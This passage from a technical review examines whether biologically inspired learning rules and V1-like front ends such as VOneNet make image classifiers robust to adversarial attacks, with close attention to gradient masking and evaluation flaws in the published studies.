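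Sign-symmetry gives the attacker much more information. If the forward weights follow a bell curve, their signs alone have a cosine of about 0.80 with the full weights. Giving the feedback weights random sizes, also drawn from a bell curve, lowers the cosine to about 0.64. The cosines multiply from layer to layer, so in an untrained five-layer network without shortcuts between layers, they would fall to roughly 0.32 and 0.10 at the pixels. Masking should therefore be weakest for sign-symmetry with equal sizes, stronger with random sizes, and strongest for feedback alignment.

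Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with each rule and ran four white-box attacks on the full test set, with ε up to 0.1. The networks trained with feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment lost hardly any accuracy. The sign-symmetry networks lost accuracy more slowly when their feedback weights had random magnitudes than when the magnitudes were equal.

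They connect the pattern to a known trade-off: less accurate models are often more robust. In their experiments, though, the less accurate models also had noisier feedback, so white-box attacks alone cannot show whether the trade-off or the noise explains the pattern. Attacks that use no gradients can help distinguish the two, because a truly robust network should withstand those as well.

### Results without gradients

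Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran two such attacks on 500 test images. None of the alternative rules improved on backpropagation under the Square attack. Networks trained with feedback alignment or sign-symmetry withstood the few-pixel attack better than the backpropagation network, but Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout did not report the same advantage for direct feedback alignment.

*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (Hamzaoui and Baghdadi, 2025) reports results for a deeper network, ResNet-56. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training with feedback alignment or backpropagation.

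| Attack | Uses the target's gradient? | Feedback alignment | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.8% | 92.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.35 | Yes | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Square, ε = 8/255 | No | 34.6% | 51.6% |
| Transfer from another network, ε = 8/255 | No | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| One pixel | No | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Five pixels | No | 38.0% | 28.2% |

The PGD attack could change each pixel eleven times as much as the Square and transfer attacks, yet it reduced the feedback-alignment network's accuracy far less than they did. The backpropagation network was more accurate than the feedback-alignment network under the Square and transfer attacks, partly because it started with higher accuracy. But it also kept a larger share of its starting accuracy (56% versus 53% under Square, and 49% versus 38% under transfer).

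The five-pixel result is the best evidence that feedback alignment makes some difference to robustness. Gradient masking can't explain it, because the attack doesn't use gradients, and feedback alignment has a ten-point advantage despite its much lower starting accuracy. The advantage appears once the attack changes at least two pixels. However, the attack's search was very small, with ten candidates over ten rounds, and a more thorough search might find weaknesses it missed. Tolerating a few heavily altered pixels is also a narrow kind of robustness if faint changes across the whole image still fool the network.

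The paper's main proposal is a network whose layers use different learning rules, selected by an automated search. It classified 95.16% of clean images correctly and kept 58.54% accuracy under the Square attack and 53.54% under the transfer attack, more than ResNet-56 with any single rule. But the search also selected the architecture, and the robustness comparison doesn't include that architecture trained with backpropagation, so the gain could come from either the architecture or the learning rules. This network, too, lost more accuracy under the transfer attack than under the much larger PGD attack, where its accuracy was 60.6%, so the PGD figure is not a reliable measure of its robustness.

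Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. They took existing networks pretrained on ImageNet with backpropagation and fine-tuned them on each new task with either backpropagation or sign-symmetry. Under FGSM and a five-step PGD attack, the sign-symmetry versions scored up to 71.88 percentage points higher. They also did better at retrieving related images. At ε = 0.5, retrieval precision on ImageNet fell to about 12% after fine-tuning with backpropagation but stayed near 40% with sign-symmetry.

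The advantage disappeared under two black-box attacks that use only the network's decisions. Under one of them, ResNet-18 scored 68.7% on everyday scenes from the MS COCO collection after training with backpropagation, and 18.7% with the equal-sized version of sign-symmetry. On CIFAR-10, however, a version with random sizes scored higher than backpropagation, by 18.75% to 9.38%. Berriche and colleagues found no overall tendency in either direction. They attribute the white-box gains to approximate gradients that obfuscate the attack, which is largely consistent with masking. They suggest that fairer comparisons would need attacks designed for these learning rules.

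The sample also seems to have been very small. The paper reports attacks on 5,000 images per dataset, but nearly all its classification accuracies are multiples of 1/32, such as 90.62%, 93.75% and 96.87%. Accuracies measured on 5,000 images would rarely fall on those values, while a single batch of 32 images, the batch size used in training, would always produce them. Such a small sample would also explain why ResNet-18 scores 87.5% on ImageNet in this paper, when Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout reached only about 70% with the same architecture.

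A gap of 71.88 points would then mean 23 images out of 32, which is too many to be due to chance. But many of the differences under black-box attack are only two or three images, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either rule. Similar caution applies to Hamzaoui and Baghdadi's figures, because nearly all their nonzero ResNet-56 accuracies under gradient attacks are multiples of 1/128, and the feedback-alignment network scored 67.2% under one of these attacks, higher than on clean images.

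### Attacking with the true gradient

Giving the attacker the correct gradient would settle the matter directly. The learning rule and its feedback weights are used only during training. After that, the network uses only its forward weights to turn an image into class scores. An attacker who can read the forward weights can copy them into an ordinary network of the same shape and run backpropagation on the copy. If the target network doesn't use spikes, the copy gives the same output for every image, so it also has the same gradient.

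Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, did this and called it a "hybrid attack". They compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment, and a local-error rule that gives each layer its own loss through a fixed random readout. The networks were versions of LeNet-5, some with ordinary units and some with spiking neurons, which accumulate input and fire an all-or-nothing pulse when the total crosses a threshold. They were tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and DVS Gesture, a set of hand gestures recorded by a camera that registers changes in brightness. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Lin and Sengupta averaged results over five independent training runs.

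These small networks allow a fairer comparison than the deep ones because their clean accuracies are closer. Without spiking neurons, backpropagation reached 74.41% on CIFAR-10, feedback alignment 71.12%, direct feedback alignment 68.34%, and the local-error rule 64.61%. Lin and Sengupta also measured damage as the share of clean accuracy lost, so a network did not look fragile just because its clean accuracy was lower.

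The three alternative rules looked more robust than backpropagation, especially on CIFAR-10, when the attack followed each network's own feedback pathway. Attacks that used the true gradient were much stronger against the same trained networks. This was true on all the datasets, with and without spikes, and under both PGD and FGSM. It was also true in a black-box setting where the attacker trained a substitute network with the same local rule and then ran backpropagation through it. Lin and Sengupta conclude that the apparent robustness is largely an artifact. They treat random feedback as a source of gradient masking distinct from the three that Athalye and colleagues had described.

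Spiking networks still lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. Those with recurrent connections generally withstood the hybrid attack better than those without, but not when trained with feedback alignment on CIFAR-10. These remaining differences concern spikes and recurrence more than the learning rule, and they may shrink further. A spike has no usable gradient, so even the hybrid attack has to substitute a smooth approximation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues show in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* that such approximations can make gradients vanish, which makes the measured robustness unreliable.

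The iterated attack was also crude. It took three steps of 0.07 per pixel, each larger than the entire limit for CIFAR-10 (ε from 8/255 to 16/255, or about 0.03 to 0.06). Finer steps might have lowered accuracy further for every rule, including backpropagation. The non-spiking FGSM comparison avoids both problems and is the cleanest test of the learning rule, although FGSM is a weak attack.

Random feedback can still protect a network if the attacker cannot read the forward weights. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout cite 2021 work by Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues, who used direct feedback alignment to fine-tune pretrained models with an optical processor that physically hides parameters. Concealment may be useful in practice, but it does not make the network's outputs any more stable, and it offers little protection against an attacker who queries the model or trains a substitute.

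### What a fair test of a learning rule requires

A learning rule could still affect robustness by leading the network to different forward weights. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate feedback alignment, cites theoretical work that found that feedback alignment tends to reach different solutions from backpropagation. Whether those solutions are more robust is unknown, and testing this requires more care than most of these studies took.

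The attack has to use the exact gradient of the forward computation, whatever rule trained the network. Software for feedback alignment replaces the backward pass inside each layer, and a standard attack library then uses the replacement without any warning. A simple check is to change a few pixels slightly, measure how the loss changes, and compare the result with the gradient the attack is using. According to the same audit, evaluations of feedback alignment usually report task accuracy and the cosine between its weight gradient and that of backpropagation. That cosine can be high even when the gradient at the pixels is almost random.

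Comparisons between feedback alignment and backpropagation also need to match the networks' clean accuracy. A network that misclassifies 85% of ImageNet images cannot have a robust accuracy above 15%, and one that has learned little may react weakly to all changes, including those that should alter its answer. Researchers could match clean accuracy by stopping the backpropagation network's training early or by making that network smaller. If it were then just as robust as the feedback alignment network, the learning rule would not explain the robustness.

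The networks must be trained several times, with new forward and feedback weights each time, because a single draw of small random filters can shift the results for a whole test set. The test set must also be large, because at an accuracy near 50% the standard error is about nine percentage points with 32 images, two with 500, and half a point with 10,000. The test should also include the usual checks for gradient masking, such as black-box attacks and an attack of unlimited size.

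All five robustness studies of feedback alignment and sign-symmetry concentrated on adversarial attacks, where these rules were most likely to produce a misleading result. It would be useful to also test the networks on blur, noise and other ordinary corruptions, because gradient masking does not affect those tests and they are closer to the conditions under which people see well.

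## Networks trained with Hebbian, predictive coding and other local rules

Feedback alignment changes only the weights that backpropagation uses to carry the error backward, while other local rules differ from backpropagation more. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active together, without any error signal in the hidden layers. Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding use an error, which they obtain by letting the network's activity settle into a stable state. Any of these rules can affect robustness only through the weights it produces or the architecture it requires, so a rule that finds the same weights as backpropagation and differs only in how it reaches them should leave the network about as fragile.

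### Hebbian learning with competition

Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, trained a layer of 2,000 units on handwritten digits without showing it any labels. Each unit *k* computes how well the image *x* matches its own weights *w*, giving a score *u*. A softmax function then turns the scores into shares *y* that add up to 1, so a unit that matches well takes activity away from the others. Each weight changes by

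$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\,y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik})$$

The first term is Hebbian and increases a weight when its pixel is bright and its unit is winning. The second term limits growth. Multiplying the rule by the weights and summing shows that a unit's squared weight length changes in proportion to *y u*(1 − ‖*w*‖²), so the length always moves toward 1. The average change is zero when each weight is proportional to the average brightness of its pixel, with each image counted according to the unit's share of the activity. A unit therefore learns an average of the images it wins, such as fours in one style of handwriting. Backpropagation instead strengthens the weights from whichever pixels help separate the classes, so the two methods learn different weights.

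Moraitis and colleagues then used labels to train a linear classifier on the units' outputs. SoftHebb with this classifier reached 97.80% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.65% for a network of the same size trained with backpropagation. They attacked both networks with PGD, using 200 steps and five random restarts. The backpropagation network fell to about 50% accuracy at ε = 16/255. SoftHebb fell that far only at ε = 64/255, where the backpropagation network was already at zero. SoftHebb also tolerated random noise better, and the same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

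This attack used the true gradient, because a trained SoftHebb network is an ordinary feedforward network with no random feedback pathway that could mislead the attacker. Moraitis and colleagues did not report a gradient-free attack, but their attacked images are evidence against gradient masking. An image of a four that fooled SoftHebb looked like a zero after the attack, whereas a useless gradient would normally produce something closer to noise.

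The stored averages may explain this. To make unit B score higher than unit A, an attacker has to raise B's score relative to A's, and the slope of that difference is roughly *w*_B − *w*_A. If B stores an average zero and A an average four, following the slope means drawing a zero and erasing a four.

Two control experiments tested other explanations for SoftHebb's robustness. A backpropagation network with a softmax in its hidden layer was still less robust than SoftHebb, so the softmax alone does not explain the result. K-means, a standard clustering method that also stores averages, and principal component analysis were less robust too. But K-means reached only 53.64% accuracy with a softmax, so it was tested with a different nonlinearity. The comparison therefore changed both the features and the competition between units, and is not clear evidence against the explanation that SoftHebb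 is robust because it stores averages.

Digits are an unusually favorable case because images of the same digit resemble one another pixel by pixel. Moraitis and colleagues attribute SoftHebb's success on MNIST to how well the digits cluster. Photographs of dogs vary so much that their average does not look like a dog. SoftHebb's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 50.27%, and there is little reason to assume its robustness on digits would carry over to photographs.

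### A sparse network with neurobiological constraints

Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, used a different form of competition:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,z_j\Big(x_i - \sum_k z_k w_{ik}\Big)$$

Here *z* is a unit's activity, and the sum is the layer's reconstruction of input *i*. Each unit learns only from what the layer has not reconstructed, which pushes units toward different features. After every update, the training procedure sets negative weights to zero, so all connections are excitatory. The output layer also uses a trial-and-error rule. The procedure perturbs its weights at random, measures whether the error rises or falls, and adjusts them to reduce the error. On average these adjustments follow the gradient, so the training differs most from backpropagation in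 the hidden layers.

Inoue and colleagues compared this network with one trained by backpropagation, also without negative weights. They attacked both with FGSM and 40-step PGD with a step size of 0.01, apparently on MNIST. They report that their network's accuracy stayed stable under PGD up to ε = 0.1 and then declined linearly, while the backpropagation network's accuracy fell sharply. A third network, trained with an earlier Hebbian rule by Krotov and Hopfield, declined gradually under FGSM but sharply under PGD, so a Hebbian rule alone is not enough for robustness to PGD.

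Sparsity doesn't explain the difference either, since about 90% of the weights were zero in both networks. Inoue and colleagues point instead to what the weights encode. Backpropagation strengthened connections at the borders of digits, where the classes differ most, while their rule captured central strokes that many versions of a digit share.

The standard software for such networks would give the attacker the true gradient, but the study includes no gradient-free attack or other check for gradient masking. This is a significant gap because each layer normalizes its activity, cuts off negative values and rescales the result, which can shrink gradients. Inoue and colleagues blame vanishing gradients for the failure of backpropagation in a ten-layer version, which reached only 11.35% accuracy, and gradients too small to train a network are also of little use to an attacker. Two results count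 against masking, however. PGD did more damage than FGSM, as it should, and the shallow backpropagation network was easy to attack even though it had the same normalization.

Even if the plateau is real, a limit of 0.1 is modest for MNIST. Most of its pixels are close to black or white, so a network can withstand such changes by ignoring small differences in brightness. SoftHebb didn't lose half its accuracy until the limit reached about 0.25. The new network was also less accurate to begin with. With the ban on negative weights and an output layer trained by backpropagation, it scored 94.20% on MNIST, compared with 94.47% for the network trained entirely by backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 33.98% and 36.28%.

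### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio proposed equilibrium propagation in 2017 for networks whose connections run in both directions. Training on an image has two stages. In the first, the image stays fixed while the units repeatedly adjust to one another until their activity stops changing. In the second, a small extra force of strength *β* pulls the output toward the correct label, and the effect spreads backward through the network as it settles again. An improved version also runs the second stage with the force reversed. For a fully connected layer, the weight change is then

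$$\Delta W_{n+1} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(s_{+}^{n+1}\,(s_{+}^{n})^{\top} - s_{-}^{n+1}\,(s_{-}^{n})^{\top}\right)$$

where *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the activities in layers *n* and *n*+1 after the pull toward the label and away from it. Connections grow if their two units are more active together when the answer is better. Each update uses only the activity at the two ends of a connection.

As *β* shrinks, this difference approaches the gradient of the loss for the same two-way network, so the rule mostly finds weights that backpropagation could also find. It doesn't solve the weight transport problem, because each connection must have the same strength in both directions. The architecture does change, however, because a trained network still has to settle before it can classify an image.

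In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) compared energy-based networks with feedforward networks of similar size, which were trained with and without adversarial examples. The energy-based networks had four convolutional layers and a final readout layer. "Energy-based" refers to the function that governs how a network's activity settles. The table gives accuracies averaged over five training runs. The PGD limits apply to the overall length of the change to an image, and a length of 1 is equivalent to changing every value in these small images by about 4.6/255.

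| Dataset and attack | Uses gradients? | Equilibrium propagation | Backpropagation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | | 88% | 88% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, length 0.49 | Yes | 44% | 15% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, length 1 | Yes | 15% | 11% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, Square, ε = 8/255 | No | 47% | 13% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100, none | | 64% | 67% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, ε = 3/255 | In part | 27% | 15% | 51% |
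| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | In part | 6% | 7% | 26% |

The white-box attacks followed the exact gradient through the settling process. Mansingh and colleagues also checked whether settling hid the gradient, by attacking the network after different numbers of settling steps. The attack grew stronger with more steps and leveled off at around 60 to 70, whereas it would have weakened if settling hid the gradient. The network also did far better than the feedforward one against the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients. Of the local rules in this section, equilibrium propagation has the best-tested evidence of some real robustness.

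However, the advantage is limited to small perturbations. Mansingh and colleagues describe their networks as comparable in robustness to adversarially trained ones, which is nearly true under the Square attack but not under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations at the usual limit of 8/255, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 6%, slightly below that of the ordinary feedforward network and far below that of the adversarially trained one.

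Some of the published numbers also look wrong. The AutoAttack accuracies for equilibrium propagation on CIFAR-10 are identical to the PGD accuracies, although the two attacks used different kinds and sizes of perturbation. This is probably a copying error, and it weakens the claim that similar results under the two attacks rule out masking. One adversarially trained network scored 79% under a very weak PGD attack but 74% on clean images, which is hard to explain if both figures come from the same test. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, at its strongest setting, left the equilibrium-propagation network with 29% accuracy on CIFAR-100. PGD with perturbations of length 1 had already cut accuracy to 11%, so Carlini and Wagner's attack evidently missed perturbations that fool the network.

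On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where masking is not a concern, the equilibrium-propagation network outperformed the others on every type of corruption except changes in contrast. The adversarially trained networks did poorly there.

It is still unclear whether the learning rule contributes to the robustness. Mansingh and colleagues changed the rule and the architecture together. Their baseline was a feedforward network with batch normalization, while the network trained with equilibrium propagation ran in both directions and settled into a stable state. A comparison is still needed with the same two-way network trained by backpropagating through its settling steps. I would expect similar robustness, because equilibrium propagation approximates the same gradient.

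 The observed advantage would then belong to the two-way connections.

### Predictive coding as a training rule

Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex in which each level predicts the activity of another and passes on only the errors. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, sets out how it can train a classifier. Every layer has adjustable activities *v*, which start at the values from a normal forward pass. The procedure then fixes the image at one end and the correct label at the other, and adjusts the activities in between to reduce the total mismatch between each layer and the prediction from the layer before it:

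$$F = \tfrac12\sum_{\ell}\lVert e_\ell\rVert^2, \qquad e_\ell = v_\ell - W_\ell\,\phi(v_{\ell-1})$$

Once the activities settle, each weight changes in proportion to the remaining error at its receiving unit times the activity of its sending unit. At that point the errors in the hidden layers satisfy

$$e_\ell = \left(W_{\ell+1}^{\top}\,e_{\ell+1}\right)\odot\phi'(v_\ell)$$

This has the same form as the backward sweep of backpropagation, including the troublesome *W*⊤, but the activities have changed since the forward pass. Some versions remove this difference by holding the predictions at their forward-pass values, and Rosenbaum shows that these versions are equivalent to backpropagation. A network trained this way ends up with the same weights as one trained with backpropagation, and therefore the same robustness.

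The strict version of predictive coding produces different updates from backpropagation. In a five-layer network trained on MNIST, Rosenbaum found that it reached similar accuracy, although the updates in the first two layers differed substantially from the true gradient. Millidge (2022) proves in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* that the strict version converges to critical points of the backpropagation loss, where the gradient is zero. A large network has many such points, and the proof does not determine which one training reaches. The final weights could therefore differ from those found by backpropagation in ways that affect robustness.

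*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes prospective configuration, in which a network first finds the activity that learning should produce and only then changes its weights to make that activity permanent.

A small example shows why the order matters. An input of 1 drives one hidden unit, which drives two outputs, A and B. All three weights are 1 and there is no nonlinearity, so both outputs are 1. Now the target for A becomes 0, while the target for B stays at 1. With backpropagation, the only error is at A, so the weight into A and the weight into the hidden unit both fall. The second change also lowers B. With predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at 2/3, a compromise between the input and the two targets. The weight into the hidden unit still falls, but B's prediction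 is now too low, so the weight into B rises and offsets most of the drop in B. After one step of each rule, sized separately to bring A down to 0.78, B is 0.88 with backpropagation and 0.96 with predictive coding.

This helps the network learn without disturbing what it already knows, but it does not imply resistance to adversarial examples. The robustness results that Mansingh and colleagues and Lin and Sengupta cite for predictive coding come from networks that also use it to process test images, so they don't isolate the effect of the training rule. A simple, clean test would be to train a network with the strict version, run it as an ordinary feedforward network, and attack it with the true gradient and with Square.

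### Sharp minima, few examples and changing tasks

Local rules could also affect ordinary generalization, meaning accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) linked biologically plausible rules for recurrent networks to worse generalization and to sharper minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply.

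A simple calculation suggests how an imprecise rule could end up in a sharp minimum. Near a minimum with curvature *h*, a gradient step of size *η* multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *ηh*. Training can settle there only if *h* is below 2/*η*, because otherwise each step overshoots by more than the last. If a rule moves the weights only half as far along the gradient, this limit doubles, so training can settle in minima twice as sharp.

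It is less certain whether sharpness itself causes the poor generalization. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studied networks that first memorize their training data and then, much later, suddenly begin to generalize. Training that favored flat minima made networks generalize sooner if they would have done so anyway, but was not enough by itself to make them generalize. Sharpness also concerns changes to the weights, while adversarial robustness concerns changes to the image, so a result about one does not settle the other.

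Local rules look better when data are scarce or arrive in sequence. According to Millidge, strict predictive coding matches backpropagation on standard training and generalization, and outperforms it when a network learns from one example at a time, from few examples, or from a series of tasks. Moraitis and colleagues found that SoftHebb was more accurate than backpropagation after a single pass through MNIST, though backpropagation overtook it with further training. With one example per class, the sparse network of Inoue and colleagues reached 45% to 55% accuracy, more than the backpropagation network. The Krotov and Hopfield network reached only 10% to 20%, so this benefit, too, depends on the particular Hebbian rule.

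### How far the rules scale

Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues extended SoftHebb to networks with up to five hidden layers in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022). With a linear classifier on top, it reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.3% on ImageNet. An 18-layer network trained with backpropagation reaches about 70% on ImageNet.

Results from 2026 are better when the rule is less strictly local. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) adds global guidance to the local rule and reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also applies the method to the deeper networks VGG-16 and ResNet-20. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) found that strictly local Hebbian variants did not scale reliably to deeper networks. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026)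 assigns a class to every neuron so that several layers can learn together without gradients.

The two settling methods are limited instead by how long they take on ordinary chips. Rosenbaum's strict predictive coding took about four times as long as backpropagation on MNIST and failed to converge on a six-layer network for CIFAR-10. Mansingh and colleagues needed ten hours to train one small CIFAR-10 network, and found the outcome sensitive to the training settings and the random starting weights. They expect that special hardware, which would settle through its own physical dynamics, would remove much of the training time.

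The Hebbian robustness results come from tests on images of digits and clothing, using much smaller networks than those behind the best accuracy results. Repeating the attacks on the multilayer version of SoftHebb would show whether the robustness persists when the units no longer store averages of whole images.

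## Networks with a model of early visual areas at the front

Researchers can build part of the visual system into a network instead of changing how it learns. They base the network's first stage on published measurements of the retina, the thalamus or V1, keep it fixed, and train the remaining layers with backpropagation. This works on the full ImageNet dataset, but the first stage often contains noise or switch-like units, which can mask gradients.

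### An early warning

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from dendrites, the branching fibers that receive a neuron's inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on long sums of many small contributions. In a dendrite, active ion channels limit such sums to roughly 10 to 100 inputs and turn the result into something like a switch. To imitate this, Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty during training that pushes units into the flat parts of their response curves, where a small change in input hardly alters the output. For a sigmoid unit, whose output *σ*(*h*) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its summed input *h* grows, the penalty is the slope of the curve:

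$$\lambda \sum_{\text{units}} \sigma(h)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(h)\bigr)$$

On MNIST, a convolutional network trained with a penalty of this kind kept 98.45% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.25, compared with 83.83% after adversarial training and 5.62% for an ordinary network.

The following month, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. More than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

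The zero gradients came from rounding. A sigmoid unit with a summed input of 50 has an output so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, which makes the computed slope 0. If the input is first divided by ten, the output is still 0.993, but the slope is about 0.0007, which the computer can represent. Brendel and Bethge computed gradients on a copy of the network with each unit's summed input scaled down in this way, then tested the resulting images on the original network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar correction reduced the accuracy of a saturated network with a different type of unit from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks, but anyone defending the original result now had to show that rounding did not explain it.

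### How VOneNet works

The best-known example is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They had noticed that networks whose internal activity better predicts V1 recordings also tend to withstand weak adversarial attacks better, so they built a model of V1 and put it in front of an ordinary network.

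The model begins with 512 fixed filters. Each is a Gabor filter, a small patch of stripes that fades out from the center:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\left(-\frac{x_r^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y_r^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos\left(2\pi f x_r+\varphi\right)$$

Here *x_r* and *y_r* are positions along the filter's rotated axes, *f* is the number of stripes per degree of visual angle, *φ* shifts the stripes sideways, and the two *σ* values set the size of the patch. A filter responds strongly to edges and stripes that match its orientation, width and position. Dapello and colleagues sampled the orientations, stripe widths and patch sizes from distributions measured in primate V1.

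Half of the filters feed "simple cells", which set negative responses to zero. The other half feed "complex cells", which combine two copies of a filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

$$c=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(g_{\varphi}^2+g_{\varphi+90^\circ}^2\right)}$$

When a stripe moves slightly, one copy's response *g* falls as the other's rises, so a complex cell detects the stripe without depending much on its exact position.

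The last step adds noise. A V1 neuron shown the same image repeatedly fires a different number of spikes each time, and the variance of that number is about equal to its mean. VOneNet imitates this by replacing each response *μ* with

$$R=\mu+\sqrt{\mu}\,z$$

where *z* is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses are scaled to match the spikes V1 neurons fire in 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, nearly twice the signal. The rest of the network, usually a ResNet-50 without its first block, has to learn to classify images from these very noisy responses. The noise stays on during testing.

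### VOneNet under attack

Dapello and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with 64 steps of PGD. Each attack limited the largest change to any pixel value, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the sum of the absolute changes, and they tested two strengths of each. The table compares VOneNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and one trained on both restyled images and noise chosen to confuse it.

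| Network | Clean images | Average of six attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Noise and style training | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet with ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

VOneNet comes within about a point of adversarial training under attack and keeps nine points more clean accuracy. Its training is also much cheaper.

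But the attacks were very weak. The larger per-pixel limit (ε) was 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10. The smaller was a quarter of a single brightness step, a change that would usually vanish when the image is saved as an ordinary file. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) retrained VOneNet with small modifications and found that its accuracy fell from 30.4% at ε = 1/255 to 1.2% at 4/255 and zero at 16/255.

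Their VOneNet averaged 26.1% across twelve attacks, six weak and six stronger, and an adversarially trained network averaged 31.3%. VOneNet averaged under 2% on the stronger six, so nearly all of its score came from the weak ones. If the adversarially trained network scored about 52% on the weak attacks, as it did in 2020, it must have averaged about 10% on the stronger ones. VOneNet and adversarial training therefore both protect against changes far too small for people to see, but adversarial training also protects against somewhat larger ones.

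### Attacking through the noise

In VOneNet, the attacker can compute the correct gradient for any single run because the formula for *R* can be differentiated with respect to *μ*. The noise makes each gradient partly random, but averaging the gradients from *k* runs shrinks the random part by a factor of about √*k*.

Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of the attack. At ε = 1/255 this lowered VOneNet's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%, so an attacker who ignored the noise would have overestimated its robustness by six points. They then searched for the best step size and averaged up to 128 gradients on a sample of 500 images. The best combination lowered accuracy to 26.0%, and running it for 1,000 steps lowered it by only another half point. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.8%. Averaging removed the entire benefit of the noise in the case Popovic and colleagues examined,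 but most of the benefit survived here.

Some doubt about any defense that relies on randomness is still reasonable. According to a copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench accepts only networks that always give the same output for the same input, because defenses that break this rule often only make gradient-based attacks harder. VOneNet with its noise on does not qualify under this rule.

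The best answer to this objection is an experiment in which Dapello and colleagues trained VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off before attacking it. This made the network deterministic, so the attacker could compute exact gradients, but the network still kept more than half of its gain in robustness. A different white-box attack, which searches along the boundary between classes, gave nearly the same accuracies as PGD. Much of the benefit must therefore be in the weights that the later layers learned.

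Leaving the noise out of training as well cut average accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, to 20.5%, four points above the ordinary ResNet-50. The V1 filters and cell types alone thus account for about an eighth of VOneNet's gain under attack. Dapello and colleagues also added the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 after its first block, which gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement across attacks and corruptions. The filters make the noise much more useful, but nobody has worked out in detail why.

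The noise plausibly helps because the later layers have to give the right answer while their inputs fluctuate widely, so they learn to ignore changes smaller than the fluctuations. They would ignore a faint adversarial change but not a larger one, which would explain the collapse at 4/255. Dapello and colleagues' tests of other settings are consistent with this. Adding filters made VOneNet better on clean and corrupted images but worse under attack, as expected if independent noise partly cancels when a layer pools many filters. Counting spikes over a shorter time, which makes the noise relatively larger, made the network slightly more robust.

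### Which corruptions improve and which get worse

VOneNet's average gain on common corruptions is only 1.2 points because large gains on some corruptions are offset by large losses on others. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images, from 26.1% to 35.7% on images that look as if seen through rough glass, and by about five to seven points on each kind of random noise. It fell from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% at low contrast. It also fell on images with snow or altered brightness.

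The simulated noise explains nearly all of the loss in fog and at low contrast. Without it, accuracy was 42.1% in fog and 38.5% at low contrast, almost the same as for the ordinary network. A response of size *μ* has noise of size √*μ*, so its signal-to-noise ratio is √*μ*. Fog weakens edges, and a unit whose response falls to a quarter of its usual size has half its usual signal-to-noise ratio. The noise that protects VOneNet from adversarial changes therefore also makes it less accurate in fog, which people handle well.

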